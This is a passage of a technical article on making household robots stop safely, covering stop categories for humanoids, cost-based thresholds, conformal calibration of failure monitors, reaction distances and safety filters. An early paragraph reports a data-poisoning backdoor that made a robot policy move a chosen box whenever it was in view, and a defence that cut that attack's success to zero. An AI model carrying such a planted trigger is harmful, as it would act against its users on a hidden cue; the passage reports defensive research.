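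SAFI did worse on one task than its averages suggest. With a bowl standing between a plate and a small dish, it finished 27.5% of runs after the later handover. When the researchers doubled the observation time, that rose to 37.5%, and the share of runs in which the gripper was still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. No drop counted as an incident, but a grip that loosens over time is worrying for a robot that may have to hold soup until an adult arrives. The incident figures also need careful interpretation. The original policy had incidents in 30.6% of the Object runs, but these were all successful runs that ended with the item touching the basket, so many may just have been ordinary releases. Each task also had at most 40 runs per handover point, and even with no incidents in 40 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

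Liu and colleagues tested one type of VLA with a single training seed and no physical robot. They also included only tasks in which a scripted hold prevented both completion and incidents. In the longer test, the script kept the bowls closer to their original positions than SAFI did and never finished the task. If a separate monitor can detect the danger, switching to the script looks simpler and more reliable. SAFI would be more useful where the policy itself has to detect when to hold. Most of the experiments didn't test this, because the task was always forbidden. An experiment on sabotaged training data came closer to testing it. The attack trained the policy to move a particular box to a chosen spot whenever the box was in view. SAFI reduced the attack's success rate from 87.5% to zero, and the policy still completed 96% of its normal tasks when the box was absent. Holding because a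 child is in view would require a similar distinction, but children vary much more than one box does.

### A humanoid in mid-stride

A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power. A walking robot in mid-stride has its weight already moving past the foot on the floor, and it stays up only if the other foot lands in time. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, makes it fall. Locking the joints doesn't prevent the fall. The *AI-SafeHumanRobot* project page from RPTU, a German university, explains that sudden braking would turn a humanoid into a standing pendulum that falls over uncontrollably.

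A fall can be much worse than a bump. If a robot of NEO's height and weight has its centre of mass halfway up, it releases roughly 220 joules when it falls flat, more than seven times its kinetic energy when walking. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but few of these machines are near people yet.

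A humanoid in mid-stride should therefore put its foot down and stop once it is balanced. This requires a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest. Agility Robotics' warehouse robot Digit now stops this way, without falling, when someone presses its emergency stop, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Such features are recent. In Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red stop button.

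A robot that can't keep its balance can still go down slowly if its joints switch to high damping, which resists movement more strongly the faster a joint moves. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for its legged robot RBQ, describes both this method and a full power cut. The button on the robot's back switches all joints to high damping, and the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to every motor, so the legs don't lock and the robot can slide or roll on a slope or stairs. The manual tells users to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground. It also warns against using the emergency button for everyday stops, because each use gives up controlled balance. A false activation can therefore be dangerous on a legged robot.

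Neura's founder told Mint that after a fault, the company's two-legged robot 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses in place. The Neura humanoid that toppled on stage was reportedly in safe-fall mode, which suggests that this doesn't always work as intended. Other manufacturers avoid the problem by using a heavy wheeled base instead of legs, which would also suit a home without stairs.

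Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, has a more graded response. It moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and may squat into a seated position if they come very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Squatting seems a good default in a warehouse, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. In the kitchen it could be the wrong one, because it would lower the soup to the height of the child's face.

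ISO's draft standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, won't settle these questions for homes because it excludes household robots. It refers to ISO 13482 as an example of a standard for non-industrial use. The draft covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and that work in places with restricted public access. It doesn't cover hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it in early 2026, ZDNet Korea reported. It was still under committee review that September. A 2025 report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE found that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing.

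### A robot that has lit the stove

Suppose the robot has lit the gas under a pan of oil when the child walks in. It is on wheels with nothing in its hands, so it could safely stand still if the stove were off. Cutting the robot's power, braking and retreating all leave the flame burning, and retreating also leaves the child alone with it. If the robot were holding a tea towel, it should put it down well away from the burner, but the flame would still be burning. The robot should therefore turn off the gas before it stops, which takes about two seconds. It should not finish the recipe first, since that could take twenty minutes.

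SAFI's holding targets stop the arm before it lights the stove, but once the burner is on, they would train the robot to stand still beside it. Other chores cause similar trouble if the robot stops halfway. An iron left face down scorches the shirt within minutes, while a plugged sink with the tap running may take a little longer to overflow. Food in an open freezer lasts for hours. A half-filled pill box may lead someone to take the wrong dose the next morning.

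For every step that leaves something running or open, designers could therefore record how long it can stay that way and which short action makes it safe. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams in factories should define approved exit states for robots that lose permission to continue. A home robot needs an equivalent exit state for the stove before lighting it. If the deadline is hours away, as with the freezer, the robot has time to ask someone, but with the iron it has to act before asking.

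A robot with a faulty arm shouldn't reach across a flame to turn off a stove, so the stove has to switch itself off with a timer or a sensor. One reasonable rule would let the robot light only stoves that can do this, but that would prevent it from cooking in many existing kitchens.

### From state to action

The table below turns the cases into rules. These rules are illustrative judgements, and they assume that the robot can tell which state it is in. A real robot would also need rules for restarting and an order in which to try the alternatives when an action fails.

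| State | Cautious action | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Arm above an empty table, touching nobody | Brake and hold | Cutting power if the joints have no brakes |
| Arm trapping someone's hand | Let the arm float so that the person can push it away | Holding position, which keeps up the pressure |
| Full pot in hand, safe surface within reach | Slow down and put the pot there | A sudden stop, or a surface the child can reach |
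| Full pot in hand, no safe surface nearby | Slow to a gentle stop and hold the pot level, out of the child's reach | Cutting power, opening the gripper or squatting |
| Humanoid in mid-stride, hands empty | Put the foot down, regain balance, then stand or sit | Cutting power or locking the joints |
| Humanoid in mid-stride with a full pot | Put the foot down, regain balance, then treat the pot as above | Sitting down next to a small child |
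| Humanoid that can't regain its balance | Sink with damped joints, away from people if possible | A rigid fall |
| Stove lit, arm working | Turn the stove off, then stop | Freezing or leaving with the flame on |
| Stove lit, arm faulty | Stop, sound an alarm and rely on the stove's own shut-off | Reaching across the flame |

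## Setting the threshold that triggers caution

Once designers know which cautious action suits each state of the robot, they have to decide how likely harm must be before the robot takes that action. One way to set this threshold is to measure harm and inconvenience on the same scale.

### Weighing the harm against the interruption

Let p be the probability that carrying on causes a loss of size L. The expected loss from carrying on is then p × L. The cautious action costs c in time and attention, and it has a probability q of causing harm of size S, so its expected cost is c + qS. Caution pays when p × L is greater than c + qS, or in other words when:

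p > (c + qS) / L

The soup figures are invented. One unit is roughly the annoyance of waiting a minute for lunch, and a severe scald to the child counts as 10,000. A sudden stop has c = 2 and, because of the splash, qS = 3, so its threshold is (2 + 3) / 10,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Putting the pot down gently takes longer but rarely spills anything, so c = 3 and qS = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.00035, or about one in 2,900. Putting the pot down gently is therefore worth doing at a lower risk than stopping suddenly.

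If an adult is in the kitchen instead of the child, and every injury would be a tenth as bad, L falls to 1,000, and qS falls to 0.3 for the stop and 0.05 for the put-down. The thresholds rise to 0.0023 and 0.00305, roughly five and nine times as high. The sudden stop is now the better choice, because the lost time matters more than a small splash. The adult can also step aside, which lowers p. A robot that can't tell a short adult from a tall child should use the child's threshold, since an unnecessary put-down is the less serious mistake.

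The formula assumes that caution removes the danger completely. If stopping prevents only half the scalds, because the child can still pull at the robot, the threshold for stopping doubles to 0.001. The probability also has to cover all the harm that caution would avoid, such as a scald at any point during the rest of the walk to the table, because almost any risk looks negligible over the next tenth of a second alone.

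### Chow's reject option and where it fails

The rule comes from work on character recognition. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine gives no answer, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a simple version with two classes, where the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. The machine should reject whenever the probability of either class is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects when that probability is between 20% and 80%.

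*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for rejecting vary from case to case. A robot needs this too, because an interruption does less harm when its hands are empty. The kitchen rule also needs the extra term qS, because a robot that stops while holding soup can still cause harm, unlike an unread character waiting for a person to look at it.

According to the 2020 paper, the robot also only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability is on, so it need not distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk when both call for caution. Showing that a risk is below 0.05% is much harder, because 95% confidence requires about 6,000 passes without a scald. A household with 180 close passes a year would need about 33 years to reach that number.

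A learned model can estimate the probability sooner, but the estimate may be wrong. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A robot could similarly have separate thresholds for heat, blades and medicine, each adjusted to how accurate its estimates in that category have been.

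The losses are just as hard to estimate. The figures above equate one severe scald with 5,000 interruptions, each with a loss of 2, and many parents would refuse to name any exchange rate between the two. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on classifiers that may abstain, notes that information about losses is often hard to obtain and describes models that use limits instead. For example, designers could cap false activations at one a week and choose the trigger that misses the fewest hazards within that cap. The cap still implies an exchange rate between scalds and interruptions, but a family can judge it more easily than a value for L.

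Another problem is that the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit. A child might be scalded so that the adults can have lunch on time. If the robot weighs total harm against total benefit, enough convenience can justify any risk to someone who never agreed to it. A ceiling on the probability of harm to children and guests would prevent this, and the robot would weigh risk against convenience only below that ceiling. An owner who may adjust the threshold for their own safety should not automatically be able to raise the ceiling.

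### Why most activations will be false

A monitor estimates whether the robot is heading for harm. If hazards are rare, even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks every step of every errand, and one step in 10,000 is hazardous. It detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps. Over 10,000 steps, it produces an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. At 500 steps a day, the household gets about five false alarms a day and one real hazard every 20 days on average.

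Even if the monitor caught every hazard, the justified share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate affects this share far more, as the table shows for the same invented household.

| False alarms per safe step | False activations per week | Share of activations that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 9% |
| About 0.03% | 1 | 25% |

The rate in the last row is one false activation per 3,500 steps, the number of steps in a week. That rate is hard to reach with current methods. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested warning systems for drivers and for a robotic gripper, and reported false alarm rates below 1% in many set-ups. The kitchen robot would need a rate about 30 times lower than 1%.

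Even the first row satisfies the cost rule. After an activation, the probability of a hazard is 0.0094, far above the put-down threshold of 0.00035. If only one hazard in 20 would have led to a severe scald, p would be 0.00047, still high enough to justify putting the pot down. So a trigger can be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be worth having. But the rule gives every interruption the same weight, and the thirty-fifth in a week is probably much more annoying than the first. By then the family may have switched the monitor off.

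### Calibrating the threshold on safe runs

Many monitors give a score instead of a probability. A higher score means that something looks more wrong, but nobody can tell in advance whether 7 is alarming. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning such scores into a threshold with a known false-activation rate. For the soup errand, with a target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Record 199 runs that ended safely and that the monitor did not see in training.
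2. Let the monitor score every moment of each run, and keep only the run's highest score.
3. Sort these 199 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 199 + 1 by 95%, which gives 190, and take the 190th smallest score as the threshold.
5. Switch to the cautious action whenever the score in a new run exceeds it.

The method requires new safe runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 runs is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of 200 positions in the ranking, and ten of these lie above the 190th score. The chance of at least one false activation during a safe run is therefore 10 / 200 = 5%.

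Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general formula for the rank, where N is the number of runs and ε the target:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies this with 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target. The rank is then 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, even the largest score would not support the target. Some monitors skip the "+ 1", including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

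The 5% applies to whole runs, not steps, so a household with 100 errands a week could have five interrupted needlessly. To get down to one, it would need a 1% target and at least 99 safe runs. Feldman and colleagues explain that the percentage is also an average over all the sets of runs the designers might have collected. With a particular set of 199 runs, the true rate will usually lie between about 2.5% and 8%. With 19 runs, it will exceed 15% nearly one time in twenty.

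Calibrating a monitor on safe runs does not limit how many hazards it misses. A monitor that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way to keep false alarms to 5% of safe runs, but it would miss about 95% of hazardous runs. To limit misses, designers need examples of hazardous runs. Luo and colleagues rank the scores of unsafe examples instead of safe ones, and find that about 30 are enough to keep misses to 5% without too many false alarms. With only nine, such a trigger would have to fire in at least half of all safe situations to meet the same target.

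Designers should not collect thirty dangerous runs with a real toddler. Feldman and colleagues have a person watch a robot, possibly in simulation, and stop it as soon as its behaviour looks unsafe. Their method treats situations that resemble the stopped ones as suspect and needs only about 25 unsafe runs. The guarantee covers what that person would have called unsafe, which may not match what would have hurt someone. To test the soup task, designers could use cold water and a child-sized dummy, although a dummy doesn't change direction without warning as a toddler can.

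Luo and colleagues caution that the guarantee limits the chance of missing each hazard but doesn't prevent misses from clustering. Clustering matters more to manufacturers than to families. If a popular new saucepan causes the monitor to make errors, thousands of robots may miss the same hazard in the same week.

The guarantee can also fail when the home changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons the calibrated rate may no longer hold. A toddler starting to walk would be another such change in a household.

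How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs stayed stable when the robot got unfamiliar tasks. But when *SAFE* (2025) applied existing thresholds to new tasks, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the calibration set. This improved detection under changed conditions, but they acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee. A home robot should probably recalibrate regularly, which requires someone to confirm that its recent runs were safe.

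### Average loss, worst case and the tail

The cost rule minimises the average loss, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe can count for less than a daily nuisance. Designers who dislike this could instead judge each action by its worst possible outcome, or by the average over its worst few outcomes, known as the tail risk. The table compares the three methods for the soup. Carrying on has a 0.0003 chance of the severe scald, while putting the pot down brings a certain loss of 3 and a 0.00005 chance of the same scald.

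| Criterion | Carry on | Put the pot down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3 | 3.5 | Carry on |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | 300 | 53 | Put it down |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,000 | 10,003 | Carry on |

The worst-case criterion gives a silly answer here. Both options can end in a scald, so it favors the one that doesn't also delay lunch, even though that one is six times as likely to scald someone. The criterion makes more sense earlier, when the robot is deciding whether to pick up the pot, because the worst result of leaving the soup on the stove, with the stove off, might be a cold lunch. But almost any chore can go badly wrong, so a robot that always followed this criterion would do very little housework.

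Tail risk seems the better way to be stricter. If a is the share of worst outcomes that counts, and p and q are both smaller than a, the threshold becomes:

p > (a × c + qS) / L

Setting a = 1% lowers the put-down threshold from 0.00035 to 0.000053. The interruption now gets only a hundredth of its full weight, while the harm that caution itself can do still gets full weight. This partly protects people who did not agree to the risk, because other people's convenience can hardly outweigh it. The lower threshold also causes more false activations, and no data can settle whether a should be 1% or 10%. The calculation still depends just as heavily on a probability that nobody can measure directly.

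### Warning, slowing and stopping

A robot can respond to risk in stages. It can warn people, then slow down, and stop only if the risk keeps rising. In the soup example, the last stage is putting the pot down. Milder responses leave fewer tasks unfinished but also prevent fewer scalds. The table's figures for unfinished tasks and for the share of scalds prevented are again invented.

| Response | Cost (c + qS) | Scalds prevented | Best when p is |
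|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | None | Below 0.0001 |
| Warn aloud | 0.2 | 20% | 0.0001 to 0.00015 |
| Slow down | 0.8 | 60% | 0.00015 to 0.000675 |
| Put the pot down | 3.5 | All | Above 0.000675 |

A stronger response is worthwhile when the extra harm it prevents outweighs its extra cost. Putting the pot down instead of slowing costs another 2.7 and prevents another 40% of scalds, so the threshold is a scald risk of 2.7 / (0.4 × 10,000) = 0.000675. Without the milder responses, the robot would put the pot down at a risk of 0.00035, so being able to slow down nearly doubles the risk at which it has to interrupt the errand.

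Designers can do the same with a score that isn't a probability by calibrating each stage separately. From the 199 safe runs, the 160th smallest score gives a 20% target, which may be tolerable for slowing down, and the 198th gives a 1% target for putting the pot down. Feldman and colleagues' method also produces a continuous measure of safety that could trigger these stages.

Each stage also needs different thresholds for entering and leaving it. Suppose the robot slows when the child is within two metres and speeds up as soon as she is farther away. If she rocks back and forth at that distance, the robot will keep changing speed and slosh the soup each time. Speeding up only once she has been at least 2.5 metres away for three seconds prevents this, though the robot walks slowly for a few seconds longer. The condition for picking the pot up again after putting it down should be stricter,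 since a mistake there brings back the whole hazard.

Combining scores over time also makes a trigger more reliable. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) added up a monitor's scores over a short window of recent moments. Using the score from a single moment flagged most successful runs as failures. The window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Even a slight delay could matter when a child runs in, so a simple distance check should probably bypass the window.

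### Whether uncertainty alone should trigger caution

Some monitors react to anything unfamiliar, on the theory that a robot outside its experience may do something dangerous. *SAFE* argues that this is too restrictive for general-purpose robots, which constantly face new tasks and can handle some of them. In a home, every new tablecloth might trigger such a monitor.

Römer and colleagues tested a compromise on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. Their monitor checks whether the scene differs from those in successful runs and whether the task policy generates widely differing options for the next movement. With the type of threshold they favoured, the monitor caught 91% of failures when it required both signs, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When it accepted either sign, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful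 runs. They still suggest accepting either sign where failures could endanger people.

The cost rule gives some reason to doubt that suggestion. Accepting either sign catches another 9% of failures but wrongly interrupts another 60% of successful runs. If each interruption counts as a loss of 3.5 and each missed failure as a loss of 10,000, accepting either sign is worthwhile only when more than about one run in 430 would otherwise end in a severe scald. At 100 errands a week, that is roughly one scald a month, and a robot that scalds people that often shouldn't carry soup. Accepting either sign is easier to justify when the response is less disruptive, such as slowing down, because the break-even point is then about one run in 1,100.

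These figures come from failed tasks, not injuries, and a robot can be in a familiar kitchen and sure of its movements while a child crawls up behind it. Uncertainty also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could do. An unfamiliar towel in the gripper can do little damage, so the robot can carry on, or ask for help if several plans still seem plausible. With an unfamiliar pot and a child nearby, it should slow down at either sign of uncertainty and put the pot down if both appear.

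## Detecting danger in time and overriding the task

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't help the child if the robot detects the risk only after she has reached the pot. The robot needs a monitor that detects danger early enough and a component that can overrule the task policy. A short calculation shows how early the warning must come.

### How far away the child has to be

In this invented example, the robot carries the soup at 0.8 metres per second. It needs 0.3 seconds to detect the child and start braking. It then brakes at 1.5 m/s², which raises the soup at the rim of the 24 cm pot by a little under 2 cm. The child runs towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Before the robot comes to rest:

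- the robot covers 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 m while reacting
- it covers another 0.8² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.21 m while braking, which takes 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 s
- the child covers 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.53) = 1.33 m.

That adds up to about 1.8 metres. If the child comes into view closer than this, she reaches the robot while it is still moving. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, including NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and for a monitor that takes two seconds to respond.

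| Robot speed | Time for a six-metre trip | Distance needed with a 0.3 s reaction | Distance needed with a 2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 4.3 s | 3.05 m | 8.15 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 7.5 s | 1.79 m | 5.87 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 24 s | 0.84 m | 3.99 m |

Slowing from 0.8 to 0.25 metres per second more than halves the distance at which the robot must detect the child, but makes the trip take 3.2 times as long. Slowing helps much less when the monitor takes two seconds to respond, because the child runs 3.2 metres before the robot starts to brake. At 0.8 metres per second, each extra second of delay adds 2.4 metres to the required distance. With a two-second delay, the robot needs a clear view of nearly six metres, which few kitchens offer, so a model that slow cannot serve as the trigger for emergency stops, however accurate it is.

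The same calculation gives a speed limit for places where the robot can't see far. If the kitchen island could hide a child until she is 1.2 m away, the robot should pass it at no more than 0.47 m/s. If she could appear within 0.48 m, no speed is low enough, because she covers that distance during the robot's reaction time. The robot should therefore slow down near the island even when no monitor has detected anyone.

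Factories use a similar calculation for robots that work near people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for such robots, defines the protective separation distance as:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the ones above: the person's movement until the robot stops, the robot's movement while it reacts, and its movement while it brakes. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r for error in the robot's. With another invented figure, 10 cm for each of C, Z_d and Z_r, the distance for the soup rises from 1.8 to 2.1 m. If a system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the assumed speed under the specification is 1.6 metres per second.

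According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition of that standard includes the specification's requirements. ISO 10218 covers only industrial robots, but the same calculation applies in a kitchen. The formula ensures that the robot has stopped by the time someone reaches it. That is enough if the robot's arm is empty, but if it is holding a pot of soup, the designers would have to allow extra time to move the pot out of the child's reach.

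### Monitors that react in a fraction of a second

The most dependable way to make a robot react to danger is to connect a safety-rated sensor directly to its low-level controller. A laser scanner, for example, sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever it hits. If something enters a preset zone, the scanner typically signals the controller within about a tenth of a second, with no learned model in between. Designers can set the robot to slow when something enters an outer zone and stop when something enters an inner one.

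A scanner of this kind can't distinguish a child from a chair leg. With a stopping zone of 1.8 m, the robot would hardly move in a furnished kitchen unless its software used a map to ignore the furniture. Someone would have to show that this software is reliable too. A scanner at ankle height also misses an arm reaching over the counter.

Failure detectors can be just as fast if they reuse calculations the task policy has already made. *SAFE* reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it turns them into a movement. In plots of these features, failing runs from different tasks landed in the same region. A small network with one or two layers converts the features into a failure score. To train it, people only need to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark when things went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond, whereas drawing ten sample movements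 and comparing them makes the VLAs 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

On simulated tasks that the detector hadn't seen in training, the better of its two versions reached an average ROC-AUC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best earlier method. This means that if one failed run and one successful run are picked at random, the failed one has the higher score 78% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

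The detector is useful but far too weak to be the only protection against a scald. In two examples on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, which would be too late if the robot were carrying hot soup. The detector also predicts whether the task will fail, not whether anyone will get hurt, so a run in which the robot scalds a child but still brings the pot to the table counts as a success.

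Such detectors also get worse when a kitchen looks different from the scenes they were trained on. Rajaprakash and colleagues varied both the training runs and the calibration runs, and did better than SAFE in all four of their set-ups. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, and averaged it over nine alarm settings. On a real arm controlled by π0, a widely used VLA, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

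The average includes settings that nobody would choose, so a well-adjusted detector might do better. In the other three set-ups, the new detector beat constant alarms by 0.04 to 0.23. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one built entirely from the team's smaller set of real runs, so a manufacturer would not have to stage many real failures.

Any monitor that relies on a camera can also fail if its image is out of date. If the camera connection hangs and keeps delivering the same picture, the kitchen floor still looks empty as the child walks up. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by comparing the images with the robot's joint readings. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed accordingly, the image is stale.

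In 2,000 simulated runs, the cameras froze while π0 was working. With ActFovea, the robot went into "safe failure" in every run, after an average of two more action steps. Without the stopping function, it carried on for an average of 259 steps.

A simpler rule, which holds the robot still whenever the image is old, failed in a different test, where images kept arriving but were always three frames late. The rule held the robot still throughout, so it finished no tasks. π0 alone finished 76% of its tasks, and ActFovea raised this to 86% by correcting for the delay. A robot should therefore respond differently to late images and to images that have stopped arriving.

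The frozen-camera test was less fair to the simple rule. The rule kept the robot still in 97% of its checks, but Yu and colleagues counted every run as an unprotected failure because the rule never formally ended the task. Safe failure means only that the system suppresses the arm's motion, sometimes after one small step backwards, and they don't claim that it prevents collisions. A robot that loses its vision while holding a pot of soup also can't look for a safe place to put it down, so it would have to remember where the last safe place was.

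### Monitors that look further ahead

Some monitors try to forecast a hazard so the robot can back away from it. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model receives the last three camera frames, the joint positions and the movement the VLA proposes. The model estimates how likely the robot is to collide, get stuck or lose control of its motion, and how soon. It makes the same two estimates for dropping an object or knocking one over.

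About once a second, a small network uses these four numbers to choose whether to let the robot carry on, save the current pose as a checkpoint, or move the arm back to an earlier low-risk pose. After a move back, the VLA tries again, and it may take a different path because it chooses its movements partly at random.

The table shows results for π0 on 24 simulated tasks, with 384 runs per method.

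| Method | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision, jam or uncontrolled motion | Runs with a dropped or disturbed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| Try a new movement without going back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Going back clearly helps, because a robot that is wedged against something often stays wedged when it tries a new movement from the same place. SafeLoop's lead over SAFE with backtracking is small enough to be due to chance. Lou and colleagues also tried halting the robot whenever their system detected a risk, and almost no runs succeeded. Since π0 alone completes 59% of its tasks, the system presumably raised an alarm in nearly every run that would have succeeded. A false alarm does much less harm when the robot only takes a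 short step back than when the alarm ends the task.

The team also ran 25 trials of each of three tasks on real robot arms: folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the robots completed about as many tasks as before.

Rollback returns the arm to an earlier pose, but it doesn't undo what has happened in the room, such as spilled soup. Lou and colleagues call a checkpoint safe when its predicted risk is low, which doesn't guarantee that it is safe. None of their hazard categories specifically covers people, and the child may have moved to where the arm was five seconds ago. Their system checks the path for collisions before moving back, but it would have to keep checking for her while the arm moves. Deciding only once a second can also add up to 2.4 m to the distance the soup robot needs.

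Video models with more general knowledge are slower still. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 438 clips, made with a simulator or a video generator, of household robots doing something dangerous. For each clip, people marked when the danger first became visible, the point of no return, and the impact. The deadline for a useful warning was 0.2 seconds before the point of no return.

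The team's own system, HD-Guard, combines two models. A fast one grades frames green, yellow or red. A red grade triggers a stop, while a yellow grade makes a larger model reason about whether the danger is real as the fast one continues monitoring.

The system's average delay was 3.10 seconds, and the fast model alone took 3.07. At that delay, the soup robot would need about 8.5 m, so even the fast model is too slow to act as a reflex. Until it detects danger, the system also checks only one frame per second. Pu and colleagues argue that it partly makes up for its delay by warning 2.4 seconds early on average, but that doesn't help when a warning comes late.

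HD-Guard warned between the first visible sign of danger and the deadline in only 15% of clips. It warned before any sign was visible in 25% and missed the danger in 32%. The highest-scoring model, InternVL3.5-8B, missed only 9% but warned too early in 54%. Every clip contains a hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often these models would interrupt safe housework. None of the models is newer than early 2026, and later ones may well do better.

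Slow monitors are better suited to dangers that build up over many seconds. One could detect a metal bowl before it goes into the microwave. Before the soup errand starts, it could detect a child playing on the floor and either limit the robot to 0.25 metres per second or have the planner wait. The scanner would then only have to respond to a sudden dash by the child.

### Safety filters

A monitor raises an alarm, but the robot also needs a mechanism that changes its movement in response. A safety filter does this by checking each movement the task policy proposes and changing or replacing any that would break a safety constraint.

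One common kind uses a safety function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits a movement only if:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast h changes, and α is a constant that the designers choose. h is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all when it reaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays in one. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

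For a 0.3 m margin around a person at a distance of d metres, h = d − 0.3. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to (d − 0.3) m/s. The limit is 0.5 m/s at a distance of 0.8 m, 0.1 m/s at 0.4 m and zero at 0.3 m. At 2 m it is 1.7 m/s, so the filter doesn't affect a robot walking at 0.8 m/s.

Among the permitted movements, the filter usually picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. It limits only the speed towards the person, so the robot can still walk past at full speed. If the policy proposes walking at 0.8 m/s at 45 degrees to the direction of the person, the robot would approach at 0.57 m/s. At a distance of 0.8 m, the filter only has to reduce that approach speed slightly.

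The constant α sets how early the robot slows down. At 0.8 m/s, it starts slowing 1.1 m from the person if α is 1, and 1.9 m away if α is 0.5. A larger α saves time but requires harder braking, because a robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α times its speed. With α = 3, the deceleration at 0.8 m/s would be 2.4 m/s², more than the 1.5 m/s² the robot can brake at without raising the soup further.

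The same method works for other quantities the robot can measure. With h = 10 − tilt in degrees and α = 1, a pot tilted by 6 degrees may tilt further at no more than 4 degrees per second. Yu and colleagues note that a system called VLSA adds a filter of this kind after a VLA to prevent collisions. But nobody can write a function like h for the wrong pills, and a filter can't keep the robot away from a child the robot hasn't detected.

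A running child can break the limit even if the robot stands still. At a distance of 0.8 m, the gap must not shrink faster than 0.5 m/s, but she closes it at 1.6 m/s, so the robot would have to back away at 1.1 m/s while carrying a full pot. If it can reverse at no more than 0.8 m/s, it has no permitted movement left once she is within 1.1 m.

Backup-policy filters are designed to avoid such dead ends. They permit a movement only if the robot could still carry out a safe manoeuvre afterwards, such as braking with the pot held level:

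1. The task policy proposes the next movement.
2. The filter simulates that movement, followed by the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the whole sequence is safe, the robot makes the movement.
4. If not, it carries out the backup manoeuvre that the filter checked one step earlier.

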